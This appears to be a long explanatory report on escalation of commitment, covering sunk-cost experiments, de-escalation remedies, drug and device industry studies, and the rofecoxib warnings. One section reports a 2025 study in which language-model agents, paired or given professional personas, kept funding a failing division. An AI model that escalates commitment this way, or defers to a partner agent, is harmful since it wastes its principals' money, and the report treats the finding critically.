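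Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 effect sizes from research dating from 1976 to 2013. On average, people with a larger sunk cost favored what they had paid for by about half a standard deviation more than people with a smaller one. Research has supported this moderate effect much more consistently than the responsibility effect.

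Roth and colleagues separated decisions to use something already paid for from decisions to continue a project. Someone who has paid for two ski trips on the same weekend only has to choose between them, at no further cost, while someone with a half-built product must spend more to get anything from it. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations for decisions about use and 0.44 for decisions to continue, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

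The second figure, 0.44, is the relevant one for technology programs. If people's answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that about 67% of those with the larger sunk cost are more willing to continue than the average person with the smaller one, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The two kinds of decision differed more clearly in how time affected them. Having paid for a ticket or holiday influenced people less as time passed, but in projects the effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the later one. Roth and colleagues suggest that people may count the elapsed time as a further investment. If so, a ten-year program is more exposed to the effect than a ten-week one. However, the findings about time come from comparing different studies, and those with long delays may have differed in other ways.

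Results varied widely across experiments on projects. In one experiment that Roth and colleagues describe, people's willingness to spend more rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. In another, players of a computer game sailed between islands and dug for treasure, paying for each voyage and each dig. Most ignored the cost of reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging there.

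In budget experiments, a project that has spent most of its money usually also looks nearly finished, so participants may keep funding it because they want to complete it. But studies that controlled for such confounds found somewhat larger sunk-cost effects than studies that didn't. The evidence for this difference is weak, but it counts against the idea that the desire to finish explains the whole effect.

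Roth and colleagues found no significant reduction in the sunk-cost effect among business students and managers, whom they classed together as familiar with economic decisions. Economics courses teach students early on to ignore sunk costs, but a company can't assume that this training makes its finance department immune.

A meta-analysis can also overstate an effect if studies that find no effect stay unpublished. To check for this, Roth and colleagues' method calculates how many missing results averaging zero would lower the average to a small effect of 0.2. For k effects that average d, the answer is k × (d/0.2 − 1), so 100 effects averaging 0.496 would require 148 missing results. That many seems unlikely, but the formula assumes the published effects are accurate, and researchers may have exaggerated those too. Roth and colleagues also left out studies whose results they could not convert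 to a common scale, including the marketing experiment that Białek and colleagues count as a failure to find escalation.

### From a classroom budget to a technology program

Most participants in this research were students, so the results may exaggerate the problem. Roth and colleagues found slightly larger effects among students than among other people in decisions about projects, although the difference could be due to chance. Only three of their samples consisted of non-students familiar with economic decisions, which is very little evidence about the people who run programs.

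The money was usually imaginary as well. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people honored sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios but did the reverse in an actual task. If hypothetical answers can mislead in this way, a questionnaire about a failing division is a poor guide to how much a manager will spend.

Staw's students also made a single decision after the bad news, whereas a program manager makes many. In a 1977 study, Staw and Fox followed people through several rounds of decisions. People invested significantly more on the third decision than on the second, so investment did not fall steadily. A single-decision experiment would miss a recovery like that, and it would also miss a manager who escalates once, learns from it and stops.

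Finally, nobody in these experiments could get hurt. The worst outcome in Staw's task is a poor return for an imaginary company, while a manager who dismisses a crash report risks other people's safety. Budget experiments cannot show whether that danger would make her stop sooner than the students did, or make her mistake more painful to admit and so strengthen the motive Staw had in mind.

### Language models given the same kind of task

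In 2025, researchers gave a similar two-stage investment task to a large language model. Such models learn to generate text from human writing, so they might pick up human habits of judgment, and companies increasingly let them make decisions or advise on them. The experiments included 6,500 trials, but the main analysis used a single model, and newer ones may behave differently.

When the model acted alone, as investor or as adviser, it showed little escalation. Over 4,000 trials, it generally moved money away from the division that was doing badly, which Staw's students had failed to do.

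In another 500 trials, two AI agents discussed the decision. Escalation occurred in 46.2% of trials when one agent played a vice president who decided after hearing the other's advice, and in 99.2% when the two decided together as equals. At face value, this is a reason to doubt that a second AI agent will catch the first one's mistakes.

The published figures conflict, though. The average share of money going to the consumer division is reported as 0.462 for unequal pairs, 0.992 for equal pairs and 0.487 overall, but two groups of almost the same size with those averages would give about 0.73 overall. The number of escalating trials expected by chance is reported as about 68 in each group, but the reported rates imply about 182. Sixty-eight is the number of trials expected not to escalate, so someone may have swapped the labels. The 99.2% is not a safe basis for designing anything until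 someone repeats the experiment.

In all of those trials, the agents were also responsible for a failing project. The experiment included no trials in which they had inherited the project or in which it had succeeded, so it cannot show whether responsibility affected the outcome.

In the last 2,000 trials, the model played someone whose professional identity depended on a failing division and who was under pressure both at work and personally. On average, it gave that division 68.95% of a $50m budget, or about $34m. The 25th percentile and the median were both 64.61%, and the 75th percentile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least half of the answers were one of those two numbers. The trials are therefore more like one person answering the same question repeatedly than 2,000 people each answering it once.

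The model may just have been acting out its assigned character. That should still worry a company that gives its AI agents detailed professional personas, because the money would go to the failing division whether or not the model had any stake in defending it.

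## Experiments on near misses, repeated warnings and ways to stop

Staw's students got bad news only once. In experiments that repeat it, people usually pull back.

### When the bad news repeats

In 1990, Howard Garland, Craig Sandefur and Anne Rogers gave petroleum geologists scenarios that differed in how many dry wells a company had already drilled. The more dry wells in the scenario, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another one, and the less likely they thought it would strike oil. Each dry well had also added to the money spent, so a strong sunk-cost effect would have made them more willing to continue. In 2004, Brian Zikmund-Fisher reported a similar retreat after repeated negative feedback, and linked it to the expectations people form as results come in and the rules they adopt for when to stop.

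A hypothetical oil field shows why quitting can be sensible here. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the field holds oil, and that each well in a field with oil has a 40% chance of striking it. The first well has a 20% chance of success. That chance falls to 15% after one dry well, 11% after two and 7% after three. If a well costs $5m and a strike is worth $50m, the company needs a 10% chance to break even. It should therefore drill a third well if the first two are dry, but stop if the third is also dry, even though it has already spent $15m.

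Each dry well in this example is strong evidence, but with the ambiguous test described earlier, a program fell below its break-even point only after six failures, and a manager could reasonably explain away each one. *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment* also studied repeated decisions and found escalation only after ambiguous feedback. Participants had several chances to put money into marketing a software product, and half of them had a standard for judging the results.

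Repeated failures don't always reduce escalation right away. In a 1986 experiment by McCain, people making ten decisions in a row tended to escalate on the first decision after a failure and cut back later. Self-justification theory is consistent with both reactions. As *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* explains, each new failure revives the discomfort that leads people to defend their choice, but the defense may become harder to sustain.

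People who pull back can still be influenced by their earlier choices. Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, found that commitment to a failing product fell from stage to stage, but the effect of having been responsible for it did not shrink. HHU's *Neue Publikation zu Entscheidungshilfen bei Investitionsentscheidungen* summarizes experiments by Barbara Weißenberger, Christine Ohlert and colleagues in which the sunk-cost effect appeared even after unequivocal bad news. These findings are compatible with the geologists' retreat, because clear failure can make everyone less willing to continue while those who have spent more still hold on longer than those who have spent less.

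### How people judge a lucky escape

A near miss has a good outcome, unlike a dry well, which is plainly a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that people therefore count near misses as successes and feel safer after them.

In the first study, participants rated a manager in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft kept transmitting because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Students, NASA employees and contractors rated the lucky manager similarly to the successful one, and rated the manager who lost the craft significantly lower.

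The manager had made the same decisions in all three versions, so the ratings show outcome bias. Participants also grouped the near miss with the success, even though the near miss and the loss both exposed the flaw and differed only in the sun's position. An organization that treats a near miss as a success has no reason to ask what went wrong.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change people's own decisions. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to choose whether to drive on with a storm approaching. Everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. There was a 95% chance of a severe storm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, according to a 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen. Driving on therefore carried a 38% risk of wrecking the wheels. Three-quarters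 of the people who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

Some of that difference could be legitimate learning. Suppose a participant thinks a storm's true chance of wrecking the wheels is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, which averages 25%. If the rover survives three storms, the chance that the higher figure is right falls to 23%, and the average risk falls to 17%. But the experimenters supplied the 40% figure, and someone who trusts it should not change it, however many storms the rover has survived. Learning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the riskier choices to a fall in felt risk, which they distinguish from the risk people would calculate from the data.

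Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw the same kind of event as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with varying experience of the hazard.

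There is some basis for reading a near miss either as a sign of resilience or as a warning, and which reading should count for more depends on what prevented the harm. If a backup system caught the fault and works 99 times in 100, there will be about 99 near misses for every accident, and a near miss is fair evidence of resilience. If only luck prevented the harm, and it does so half the time, there will be about one accident for every near miss. A program with five near misses of this kind should have expected about five accidents, so having had none is evidence of luck rather than safety.

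Evidence from outside the laboratory is just as divided. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* (2023), a paper on farm safety, cites studies in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and others in which they became less cautious. It also cites evidence that the added caution can fade with time, which is a reason to investigate soon after a near miss.

### Limits set in advance, and judging the process

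In *Deescalation strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways of getting people to stop, using a marketing decision with disappointing results. People invested less in the failing option if they had first set minimum targets that would trigger a change of policy when missed, if the experimenters made failure less threatening to them, or if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision. Expecting to be judged on the outcome did not reduce their investment.

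The minimum target is an early version of a stopping rule, a condition set in advance that requires a program to pause or end if it is met. Unlike the budget limits described earlier, a target depends on results. In the oil field example above, a company could decide before drilling to quit after three dry wells. It would then not have to debate drilling a fourth at a point when the decision-makers might feel they had to justify $15m already spent. Medical researchers set rules of this kind before many clinical trials, but there is no recorded attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw's result on targets.

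Companies have less reason to rely on making failure less threatening, since the engineering-firm test by Dunegan and colleagues did not support it. Some companies now go further and give what Wöhrmann describes as failure awards to managers who started a promising but risky project that later had to be stopped. These awards might ease the fear of quitting and might also make managers more willing to start risky projects.

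Process accountability, which means expecting to explain how you made a decision, has received the closest scrutiny. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could but did not reproduce the original effects. In a second experiment, they made participants more strongly accountable. FORRT's atlas lists the attempt as a failed replication.

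Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, report a more favorable result from a longer task. Students played a manager at a chemical company who was mentoring a trainee through a 22-month program. At each of eight stages, they could read messages about the trainee, most of them negative, and then had to keep, dismiss or transfer him. Some expected to explain their decisions to a committee of experts at the end. This accountability led students to give up on the trainee, mainly at the later stages.

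Moser and colleagues suggest that the delay occurs because people who must justify a decision want more information first and can get it only by continuing. Each extra stage adds to their commitment, so accountability may keep a manager in a failing project longer before it helps her leave. But the study had only 76 participants in three groups, far too few to outweigh a failed replication. The accountable students also read instructions to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments, which may have influenced them as much as the committee did.

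A series of experiments on information search gives another reason to doubt that a better search will be enough. People responsible for a failing project looked for the same information as everyone else, but some of them then judged it more favorably. A manager can therefore read every negative report and still give the reports too little weight.

### Handing the decision to someone new

In experiments, people who inherit a project do commit less to it, but they cut back on good projects as well as bad ones.

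*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* gave 400 Americans Staw's original task. When the chosen division had done badly, people who had chosen it gave it $8.4m of the $20m available, and people who had inherited the choice gave it $7m. When the division had done well, the figures were $11.5m and $9m. Inheriting the decision therefore reduced support more for the successful division than for the failing one.

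*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) reports three experiments with real money. Participants played a game based on poker against a computer, paying more to reveal each shared card: 10 points, then 20, 40, 80 and 160. In some rounds, the computer placed the early bets for them. Participants were more likely to keep betting when they had placed the early bets themselves, even when an algorithm had chosen the computer's bets optimally. But they were more likely to fold too soon when the computer had placed the early bets.

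The loss from that second error can be calculated from the rules of the game. A player facing the last card has already bet 150 points and can keep her other 160 by folding. If she bets those 160 and wins, she gets 620 points, so (ignoring ties) she should continue whenever her chance of winning is above 26%. With a 35% chance, continuing is worth 217 points on average, 57 more than folding. A new manager who abandons a project in a similar position may look disciplined, and nobody will find out what the project would have achieved.

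It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. A new manager starts with no past choice to defend, but she has one once she approves more money. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested the remedy in two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* and found no evidence in the first that the effect was stable over time. FORRT's atlas lists the replication as mixed. Schmidt's product experiment, however, did find a lasting effect.

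A replacement may also share her predecessor's opinion of the project. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested their theory that people persist with what they prefer, and found that people who had inherited a project but liked it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) examines why managers keep selling new products that are failing, and identifies as one reason that old beliefs distort how managers interpret new evidence. A successor could acquire those beliefs without having made any decision, if she reads the original business case before the recent sales figures, so a company that wants a fresh judgment should show her the recent evidence first.

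### Presenting withdrawal as an action

After bad news, people often feel that they ought to do something. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) describes an experiment about two soccer coaches who both lost a match 3–0, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it alone. In the experiment, 78% of people thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret. When people learned that both teams had also lost their previous match, only 31% thought so.

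Feldman and Wong reasoned that when a project is in trouble, people will favor whichever option looks like action. They adapted a scenario from Arkes and Blumer in which a company has spent $5m of a $10m budget on a device for hiding planes from radar, and a rival launches a better one. For some participants, the project would end unless they took action to authorize more money, while for others it would continue unless they took action to stop it. Everyone rated their willingness to proceed from 0 to 100.

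| Experiment | Participants compared | Continuing is the action | Stopping is the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Hong Kong students | 82 | 57 | 40 |
| 2, Americans online | 168 | 54 | 45 |
| 3, Americans online | 198 | 50 | 39 |
| 4, Hong Kong students | 152 | 54 | 44 |

In all four experiments, people were more willing to continue when continuing was the action, although in the second the difference could have been due to chance. The combined effect was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). For the fourth experiment, this figure uses ratings that people gave after imagining how they would feel about success and failure. The difference was smaller in their ratings before that exercise, and using those would lower the combined effect to about 0.33.

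Telling managers that stopping a project is the action will change little. In the third and fourth experiments, one group read ordinary wording that didn't mention action or inaction. Their average ratings were 42 and 47, only about three points above those of people who read that stopping was the action, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the people who read the ordinary wording already understood that ending the project would require action. It is more useful to avoid describing another round of funding as the bold step.

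Rules that end a project unless somebody renews it have an advantage that the experiments did not test. In a busy company, a decision may never reach the agenda, and a project with automatic funding will then carry on while one that needs renewal will stop. Feldman and Wong asked everyone for an answer, so their result may not count against such rules, even though renewal makes continuing the active choice. The experiments also used a single scenario, and Feldman and Wong caution against strong conclusions until others have tried different ones.

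### Which remedies have the best evidence

None of these remedies has a strong record, but some have much better support than others. The ranking below is based on how many tests support each remedy and how well the results have replicated, not on how much good it would do.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the decision to someone new | Several experiments, some with real money, and conditional support from a working company | Mixed replication, and new people also quit good projects |
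| 2 | Treat a near miss as a disaster that almost happened | Experiments on several hazards | One group of researchers |
| 3 | Present withdrawal as an action | Four experiments | One paper and one scenario, with little gain over ordinary wording |
| 4 | Set minimum targets in advance | One study | No recorded replication |
| 5 | Make failure less threatening | One study | No support in a working company |
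| 6 | Judge people on their process | The original study and one small later one | A failed replication in two experiments |

The evidence for both setting minimum targets and making failure less threatening comes from Simonson and Staw's 1992 comparison, but a company has more reason to try the targets. They take little effort to write down, and even if managers ignore them, the owners will have a record of what the managers once thought would justify stopping.

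## Statistical studies of banks, drug makers and device makers

Giving a failing project to someone new has better laboratory support than any other remedy, and some lenders do this. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, studied commercial loans at an organization that tried to limit escalation by monitoring loan officers more closely or assigning a new one. Both measures reduced escalation, but some officers avoided them by resisting downgrades to the borrower's risk rating when a loan worsened.

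Suppose 100 loans have worsened, and each will lose the bank $1m if nothing changes or $0.6m under closer monitoring. If officers downgrade all 100, the bank saves $40m. If they downgrade 70 and leave 30 at the old rating, it saves $28m. If the delay also adds $0.2m to each of those 30 losses, the saving falls to $22m. A researcher who looked only at the downgraded loans would see losses 40% lower in all three cases.

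The comparison is also confounded because banks monitor the loans they already consider risky, and they would lend less to those borrowers anyway. To limit the officers' evasion, a bank could let someone with no stake in the loan set the rating, or start the extra monitoring after an event the officer can't reinterpret, such as a missed payment.

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, studied senior executives in 132 California banks over nine years. When executives left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. A researcher could follow the written-off loans to find out whether the new executives were correcting a mistake or just blaming their predecessors. If many of the borrowers eventually paid, the new executives had written off too much.

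### Companies with only one drug

Drug companies' decisions are easier to compare because most drugs go through the same stages. A phase 1 trial tests safety, typically on fewer than 30 people. Phase 2 tests safety and effectiveness on up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 may involve thousands. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues put the average costs of the three phases at about $15m, $24m and $86m in 2000 dollars. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next.

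*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered phase 1 between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies, which had products on the market and usually many more in development, took 45% of their drugs into phase 2 within two years. Early-stage companies, which had nothing on the market and often only one drug in trials, took 61%. Tumors shrank in about 6% of patients in the early-stage companies' phase 2 trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials.

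Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with agency theory. Let p be the chance that phase 2 succeeds, X the value of success, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The company should continue if

pX − I ≥ A

A manager who would lose her job if the drug died also counts a private benefit, b, and continues if

pX − I + b ≥ A

Suppose success is worth $150m, the trial costs $24m and the abandoned drug is worth nothing. The company then needs a 16% chance of success to break even. If the manager values keeping her job at $10m, she will go ahead with a chance of about 9%. Managers at a mature company also like their own projects, but a superior chooses among many drugs and has no reason to favor a particular one.

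If this is right, early-stage companies with little cash should behave better, because their managers must first persuade investors to pay. The results fit:

| Type of company | Drugs in phase 1 | Reached phase 2 within two years | Of those, reached phase 3 within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) |
| Early-stage, under $30m in cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) |

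The last figure is based on a single drug, so one more success would have doubled it. The gap in the previous column is harder to attribute to chance. But it doesn't establish that managers were protecting their jobs, because a manager who sincerely believes in a bad drug also needs money to continue, and Guedj and Scharfstein accept that b could represent over-optimism. Companies also don't get their cash at random. If investors are generous when biotechnology shares are high, some of the cash-rich companies may have been the ones that raised money for weak drugs.

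Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that larger potential rewards justified the worse odds early-stage companies accepted. The gap between early-stage and mature companies stayed at about 16 percentage points after they allowed for the size of the market and the novelty of the drug. When early-stage companies did launch a product, it earned an average of $13m in its first year, compared with $100m for mature companies. However, the sales comparison includes only seven early-stage launches, and mature companies have larger sales forces.

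Low standards can't explain everything, though. Only 8 of the early-stage companies' 96 drugs (8%) reached phase 3, compared with 16% for mature companies. If both groups had started with equally good drugs and the early-stage companies had only been less selective, they would have advanced every drug a mature company would have, plus some weaker ones. At least as large a share of their drugs would then have reached phase 3. So the early-stage companies probably had weaker drugs to begin with, ran their trials less well, or could not pay for phase 3. Even $30m in cash would not have covered an average phase 3 trial.

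Other researchers have emphasized these possibilities. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found a similar but smaller pattern and credited the large companies' experience. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* models more than 3,000 American drug projects from 1980 to 1994 and focuses on selection. Companies consider expected profits as well as scientific promise when they choose which compounds to test. Two companies' drugs can therefore perform differently even if the companies respond to bad news in the same way.

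### When a rival's drug fails

A company that stops alone may worry that its rivals will take its customers. In drug development, some of the rivals stop too.

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied 10,639 phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014, counting each drug separately for each disease. Krieger compared projects whose rivals had just failed with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose rivals had not. If the failed drug targeted the same disease through the same biological mechanism, the rate at which companies abandoned their own projects rose by 109% over the next two quarters. If it used the same mechanism against a different disease, the rate rose by 17%. The failure of a drug with a different mechanism made no detectable difference on average, but where there were few competitors it made companies more likely to continue, presumably because success was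 now worth more.

In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing Incyte's result. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of its own version even though it had obtained the drug through a $1.25bn acquisition, so any sunk-cost effect was too weak to keep those trials going.

The 109% increase is large but starts from a low base. Companies officially ended about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so the rate after a close rival's failure would be about 2.5%, and about 95% of projects would survive the two quarters after the news. Continuing them isn't necessarily escalation, because two drugs with the same mechanism can differ in chemistry and side effects, and the failure of one doesn't mean the other will fail.

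The main worry about this study is that similar drugs may fail independently at about the same time, which would make it look as if one company had learned from the other. But Krieger found no rise in terminations before the rival's announcement. The results also held among projects so early in phase 2 that their own trials had probably not finished, and when Krieger excluded projects close to their own trial end dates.

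Another problem is that some companies never announce that a project is over. Krieger calls these "zombie" projects. They stay on the books with no new trials, and a rival's failure could give the company a convenient time to officially end a project it had abandoned long before. When Krieger counted inactive projects as terminated, the average termination rate rose from 1.2% to 4% a quarter, but the response to rivals' failures looked much the same. Zombie projects also make escalation harder to measure, because a project officially recorded as continuing may involve no further spending.

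Companies with a drug already in phase 3 did not react detectably to a rival's failure in phase 2. Krieger explains this by the better evidence they had from their own trials by then. They had also spent more, so a sunk-cost effect would look the same in these data. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare projects with equally good evidence but different amounts already spent.

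Krieger also found that companies reacted less to a failure in another disease when many drugs with the same mechanism were still in trials. They may have been waiting for the next result, which is the option-value argument for continuing, with competitors paying for part of the information. But if every company waits, they can all spend too long on the same bad idea.

Krieger roughly estimates that companies would have ended 129 fewer projects, or about 5%, if they had not learned from one another's failures. This learning redirected more than $2bn of research money. Krieger cautions that the estimate can't be used to judge whether the extra terminations were wise.

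### Medical devices and serious errors

A product that fails in general use can injure many more people than one that fails in a trial. *Change and persistence with failed technological innovation* (Maslach, 2016) found that medical device makers changed direction when a novel product failed but persisted when an incremental one did. Maslach argues that persisting may be rational because companies can draw firmer conclusions from incremental failures. If a company changes only the battery in a working pacemaker and the new version fails, its engineers know to check the battery, but if an entirely new design fails, they may not know whether any part of it is sound.

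Companies may also persist with incremental products for less flattering reasons. These products usually have customers already, so companies have more to lose by abandoning them. Engineers may also treat trouble with a familiar device as routine, which is how normalization of deviance begins. If Maslach is right, companies that persist should fix the fault and later versions should fail less often, whereas the same fault should keep coming back if they have normalized it.

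Ball, Macher and Stern, in *Failures and Innovation*, used 13 years of data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to study what device makers do after a recall. A company's own recall slowed its incremental innovation, while a competitor's recall sped up both incremental and major innovation. The response to competitors' recalls appears to be the opposite of what Krieger found, but rivals learn different things from the two events. A drug that fails in trials may discredit the science behind similar drugs. A recall may come from a mistake in one company's factory, in which case rivals learn mainly that there are customers to win. The slowdown after a company's own recall may reflect caution, but it may also occur because the engineers who would have designed the next product are busy repairing the last one.

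*The When and Why of Abandonment* covers coronary stents and about two million hospital patients in Florida. It distinguishes hospitals that give up a technology because a better one has arrived from those that do so because new evidence casts doubt on it. Only the second kind of abandonment is de-escalation. The study links differences in hospitals' responses with differences in their missions and incentives.

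Even when a serious error makes a company careful, the effect may not last. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) described drug companies as swinging between learning and forgetting, with caution after a serious error giving way to other goals over time. Error counts alone would be poor evidence for this cycle. A company with a 20% chance of a serious error every year, whatever it does, would have an 80% chance of a clean year after a bad one. That would look like learning, and its next error would look like forgetting. A convincing test has to measure what the company does between errors, such as how risky the drugs it chooses are.

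Smaller failures may not prompt even temporary caution. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* uses an industry database to estimate how past results affect the chance that a drug project fails, and concludes that companies pay too little attention to their less salient failures.

### Trying to end projects sooner

In 2004, Gary Cupit, a Novartis vice-president, told an audience that "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) put the cost of a drug in trials at about $30,000 a day, or $11m for that extra year.

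Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, discuss "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to stop to an earlier stage so that fewer drugs fail in late trials. They advise telling staff and shareholders how long the new approach is likely to take, and they consider communication with financial markets particularly important. The company cancels projects immediately, but any benefit in new medicines is years away, and in the meantime investors see a shrinking list of drugs. A manager who expects the share price to fall has a reason to keep a weak drug even if she has no attachment to it.

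AstraZeneca made the best-known attempt at reform. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and sets out the "5R" framework, which requires the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential, with the right culture as a sixth factor. According to The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018), the company introduced the approach in 2011, and the share of new compounds that got through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

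That is a big improvement, but the reform can't be credited with all of it. The figures come from AstraZeneca, cover one research unit, and have no comparison group. The starting point was also unusually low. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that AstraZeneca's late-stage drugs had been failing more often than the industry average, and a company that reforms after its worst years will usually improve somewhat even without the reform. BioCentury adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so unfamiliar biology will be a harder test of the framework.

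Few compounds chosen after 2011 could have finished phase 3 by 2016, because drugs that advanced in Guedj and Scharfstein's sample took about two years to get from phase 1 to phase 2 and about two more to reach phase 3. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from compounds that AstraZeneca already had. The reform could have helped those only through later decisions about which to continue and how to test them.

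A company can also raise its success rate while rejecting drugs that work. Suppose it has 100 compounds, of which 10 would work, and develops them all. Its success rate is 10%. It then adds an early test that rejects 80% of the bad compounds and, by mistake, 20% of the good ones. It develops the remaining 26 compounds and eight of them work, so its success rate triples to 31%, but patients get two fewer medicines and the company doesn't know it has lost them. If each rejected compound would have cost $50m to develop, the company saves $3.7bn. Ignoring the cost of the test, the company comes out ahead unless the two lost medicines were worth more than $1.85bn each.

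### The projects nobody counts

Good drugs that companies stopped developing don't show up as mistakes in any of these studies. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, mature companies held back 76 drugs that they might have taken into phase 2 within two years. Mature companies may have dropped some drugs that would have worked, which could partly explain why the early-stage companies look reckless by comparison.

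Companies occasionally reverse a decision to stop developing a drug. In December 2011, the same year it introduced the 5R framework, AstraZeneca announced that it would not take its cancer drug olaparib into phase 3 for ovarian cancer. Further analysis of the phase 2 trial then showed a larger benefit in women with mutations in the BRCA genes. The company started phase 3 trials in 2013, and the FDA approved the drug in December 2014. Without that analysis, the 2011 decision would probably still look disciplined.

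We can't infer from one rescued drug how many others companies have wrongly dropped, and people are more likely to remember the rescues. A drug candidate can also contribute to later drugs. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to chemically similar later drugs and found that novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful successors. Novel candidates are also harder to evaluate, so a company that insists on clear early evidence will tend to drop the projects that would have taught the industry most. The 2023 version gives the example of DNA/rAd5, an experimental vaccine that standard methods would value at nothing because it failed, even though later vaccines drew on what researchers learned from it.

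A company could measure its mistakes directly by testing a few rejected drugs chosen at random from those that were safe enough. Ten phase 2 trials at $24m each would cost $240m, and even if all ten failed, up to 26% of the rejected drugs could still be good, by the same 95% bound as before. Selling or licensing the rejected drugs and tracking what happens to them would be cheaper, although buyers will choose the ones that look best.

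## Drug programs that continued after safety warnings

The drug studies above are mostly about drugs that did not work. Harmful drugs can be harder to recognize, because sick people have heart attacks and liver failure anyway. Rofecoxib, fialuridine and Elevidys all stayed in use after serious warnings, and each time the people in charge had a plausible reason to think they did not have to stop.

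### Rofecoxib: two explanations for the same heart attacks

Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. It tested this in VIGOR, a trial in which 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either a high dose of rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, rofecoxib cut serious stomach and bowel damage by about half, but its users had more heart attacks. The counts published in November 2000 were 17 on rofecoxib and four on naproxen. Three more rofecoxib users had heart attacks after the researchers' cutoff date, bringing the drug's total to 20.

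If the two drugs had been equally safe, a split as uneven as 17 to 4 would have occurred less than 1% of the time, so chance was a poor explanation. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The trial's investigators favored the second explanation, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* notes that the excess appeared only in non-fatal heart attacks and that, with so few events, its clinical significance was uncertain.

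Naproxen could account for the whole difference only if it prevented about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The difference is easier to explain if naproxen lowered the risk and rofecoxib raised it. For example, if the same patients would have had eight heart attacks on a placebo, naproxen could have halved that number to four while rofecoxib doubled it to 16. So even someone who believed that naproxen protected the heart had good reason to suspect that rofecoxib harmed it.

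Outside researchers raised concerns in 2001, and a 2002 analysis that included unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports showed a significant increase in serious clotting events, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Others continued to defend the naproxen explanation. The FDA wanted the heart attacks listed under warnings on the label, but Merck argued for the less prominent precautions section, where they appeared in the revised label of April 2002. KevinMD's *The Lancet on Vioxx* (2004) quotes the journal's complaint that aggressive advertising to patients "continued unabated" after the change.

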